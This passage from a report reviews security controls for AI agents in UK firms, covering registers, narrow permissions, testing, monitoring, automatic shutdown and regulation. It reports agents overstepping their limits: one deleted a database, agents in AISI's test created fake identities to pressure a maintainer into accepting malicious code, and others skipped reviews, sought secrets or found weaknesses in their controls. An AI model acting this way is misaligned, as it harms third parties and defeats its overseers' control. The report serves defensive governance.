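The evidence for ordinary security measures is better. In the Israeli study by Gandal and colleagues, six basic measures nearly halved the estimated risk for the most exposed firms. NCSC (2024) reported that businesses with Cyber Essentials, a certificate for basic security, were 92% less likely to claim on cyber insurance. Careful firms are more likely to get the certificate, so it doesn't account for the whole difference. Neither result is about agents, though some of the same measures would protect the systems that agents use.

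### A register and a named owner

A register lists each agent with its purpose, keys and permissions, and the firm blocks any agent that isn't on it. This deals with unregistered agents and with retired agents whose keys still work. The register also helps the security team contain an incident, because they know which keys to cancel. However, SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* reports that 47% of firms cannot reliably list all their agents.

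But a register doesn't stop an approved agent from causing damage. PocketOS was deliberately using the coding agent that deleted the database. LBC's *Sensitive data exposed through workplace AI* reports that in BlackFog's survey, 77% of the organisations that had exposed sensitive information through AI said a company-approved tool was involved. Approved tools aren't necessarily riskier, since staff may use them more.

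A named owner approves an agent's permissions, receives its alerts and decides when to retire it. Having an owner mainly prevents delay and neglect. Prompt injection works on an agent whether or not it has an owner, so ServiceNow overstates the case when it argues that AI security failures in many organisations will happen because nobody has decided who is in charge, rather than because of technology.

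The survey measures ownership by whether one person is accountable for agent security across the organisation, which is also of limited use to a firm with 1,000 agents. That person can set policy but can't know what every agent is doing. An owner for each agent or small group of agents would be more useful in an emergency, if that owner had the authority to switch the agents off.

### Narrow permissions

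Of the six controls, narrow permissions have the best support from documented cases. Each agent gets its own identity and only the access its task requires, with keys that expire quickly. The firm also blocks every network connection the agent doesn't need. These restrictions limit the damage from prompt injection, stolen keys and harmful actions that nobody asked for.

With a narrower token, PocketOS's agent could not have deleted the live database. AISI had a similar incident in July 2026, when agents in one of its hacking tests acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that the test had open internet access, while all of its other evaluations already used fine-grained network controls. This suggests that such controls help, but AISI was still checking past evaluations for similar behaviour when it published the report.

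SecureWorld reports that 54.5% of organisations enforce a separate identity for each agent, while another 32.2% require one but don't enforce it consistently.

Limits on access can fail. The NCSC warns that agents may discover weaknesses in the controls around them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. OpenAI's agents found such weaknesses before they attacked Hugging Face. Narrow permissions also make an agent less useful, and staff who have to keep requesting exceptions will be tempted to ask for broad access instead.

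### Security checks before release

An automated gate keeps an agent out of live systems until it passes a set of tests. Tests for a help-desk agent might include tickets with hidden instructions and a check that the agent can't open the payroll system. The gate can catch excessive permissions, known software flaws and weak resistance to familiar attacks. Under the NCSC's standard, which is stricter than any checklist, an agent is not ready for use if the firm cannot "understand, monitor or contain" its actions (quoted in Greenberg, *NCSC Releases New Guidance on Secure Agentic AI Deployment*).

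Tests often miss rare failures. If an agent does something harmful once in 1,000 runs, a test of 100 runs will miss it about 90% of the time. At 20 runs a day over 250 working days, that agent would fail about five times a year. For a gate to work, the firm also has to retest the agent whenever it changes the agent's model, instructions or access, since any of these can change how the agent behaves.

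### Real-time monitoring

Monitoring software records what an agent does and raises an alert when something looks wrong, such as a help-desk agent downloading customer records. It can catch failures that nobody predicted, including the use of stolen keys. The ICO warns that when people oversee agents less closely, harm may continue longer before anyone notices.

AISI's July incident shows both the value and the limits of this control. AISI ran the test 122 times with the developers' safeguards against hacking switched off, and in 10 runs agents took unauthorised action on the live internet. One agent created fake identities to pressure an open-source project's maintainer to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

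On 28 July AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July. AISI says monitoring built to watch the test as it ran could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

Jack Miller writes in *Cyber security* that when the security firm HelmGuard began monitoring its own agents' everyday work, it found them changing colleagues' code and skipping required reviews. One tried to fetch secrets from live systems, but the firm's defences blocked it. These actions came 50 to 100 steps into a task, so a person checking only the result would probably have missed them. HelmGuard has an interest in telling this story, but few companies publish such details.

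An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, as OpenAI's missed warning in June showed.

### Automatic shutdown

With automatic shutdown, software pauses an agent or cancels its keys when it breaks a rule or behaves strangely, without waiting for a person to act. This is most useful against failures that unfold over seconds or minutes, such as an agent copying thousands of records. Computer Weekly's *ServiceNow Knowledge 2026* (2026) reports that the kill switch ServiceNow presented at its May conference left the decision to the user. Using the switch is faster than finding the right keys, but it still requires a person to be there.

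An AI agent can do some kinds of damage with a single command, before detection software can stop it. To prevent this, a firm needs to check each action before it happens. The British company FIOR sells a gateway that does this. NCC Group, a security consultancy, assessed 72 of FIOR's security claims and found none unmet, according to Biometric Update's *FIOR AI agent gateway receives UK cyber resilience assessment*. That is good evidence that the product works as described, but not that its customers have fewer incidents.

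The largest practical problem with automatic shutdown is false alarms. If a firm's agents run 2.5 million times a year and the software stops one normal run in 1,000, it will cause 2,500 needless shutdowns a year, or ten every working day. If the firm has about two real incidents a year, fewer than one shutdown in 1,000 will be justified. Staff would soon turn the feature off. An error rate of one in 100,000 would cause 25 needless shutdowns a year, which most firms could tolerate.

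A correct shutdown can also cause harm. Stopping an agent halfway through a batch of payments may leave some customers paid and others not. A&O Shearman's *Proposed Financial Services Cyber And AI Guidance* (2026) warns that cancelling credentials or taking systems offline can disrupt an important service for longer than regulators' rules allow. Attackers could exploit this by provoking a shutdown.

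Firms should decide in advance which agents software may stop automatically. At the first sign of trouble, software could pause an agent that drafts reports. For an agent that runs hospital admissions or card payments, it may be better to block only the suspicious action and call a person. ServiceNow's finding that 66% of organisations cannot act automatically therefore doesn't mean that all of them should automate every response.

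### UK law and official guidance

As of early December 2026, no duty to monitor AI agents was in force under the UK's planned cyber law. On 12 October the government said it would explore strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and look at how organisations could report near misses, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI policy, objected that the announcement included no new regulatory powers and no timetable, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

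Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that a week later the government tabled an amendment to help it learn how AI security incidents happen, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow. On 3 November the government updated a factsheet on possible duties. Organisations covered by the rules might have to monitor their agents' actions, notify others affected by an incident and preserve evidence of what went wrong. LBC reports that these measures would first need consultation and Parliament's approval.

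Even then, they would apply to only part of the economy. The bill would update regulations that cover essential services, such as energy and transport, and some digital services, according to the UK government. It would add data centres and managed IT providers. Many large companies of the kind ServiceNow surveyed would probably still not be covered.

Miller also criticises the wording of the AI clause, which lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an agent. He argues that a firm that never watched its agents had no oversight to lose. When an MP asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her. Reporting near misses would remain voluntary, so the attempt by HelmGuard's agent to fetch secrets might never be included in an official count.

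Financial firms may face clearer expectations sooner. On 23 November the Financial Conduct Authority, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Bank of England began consulting on cyber guidance for banks, insurers and some other firms, excluding UK branches of overseas firms. The guidance would create no new rules, but A&O Shearman expects it to influence how supervisors judge whether senior managers took reasonable steps.

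For everyone else, the main official source is non-binding advice from the NCSC. In its interim advice of 20 August, the NCSC asks firms to name who is responsible for agents' operations and to make sure they can halt agents immediately, Infosecurity Magazine reports. Formal guidance will eventually replace it. The advice begins with how much autonomy the task needs, which no product can determine. The joint guidance from May also advises organisations to start small and use agents only for low-risk tasks, according to the NCSC blog reprinted by New Business. Most organisations in ServiceNow's UK sample have 100 or more agents, so they are well past starting small.
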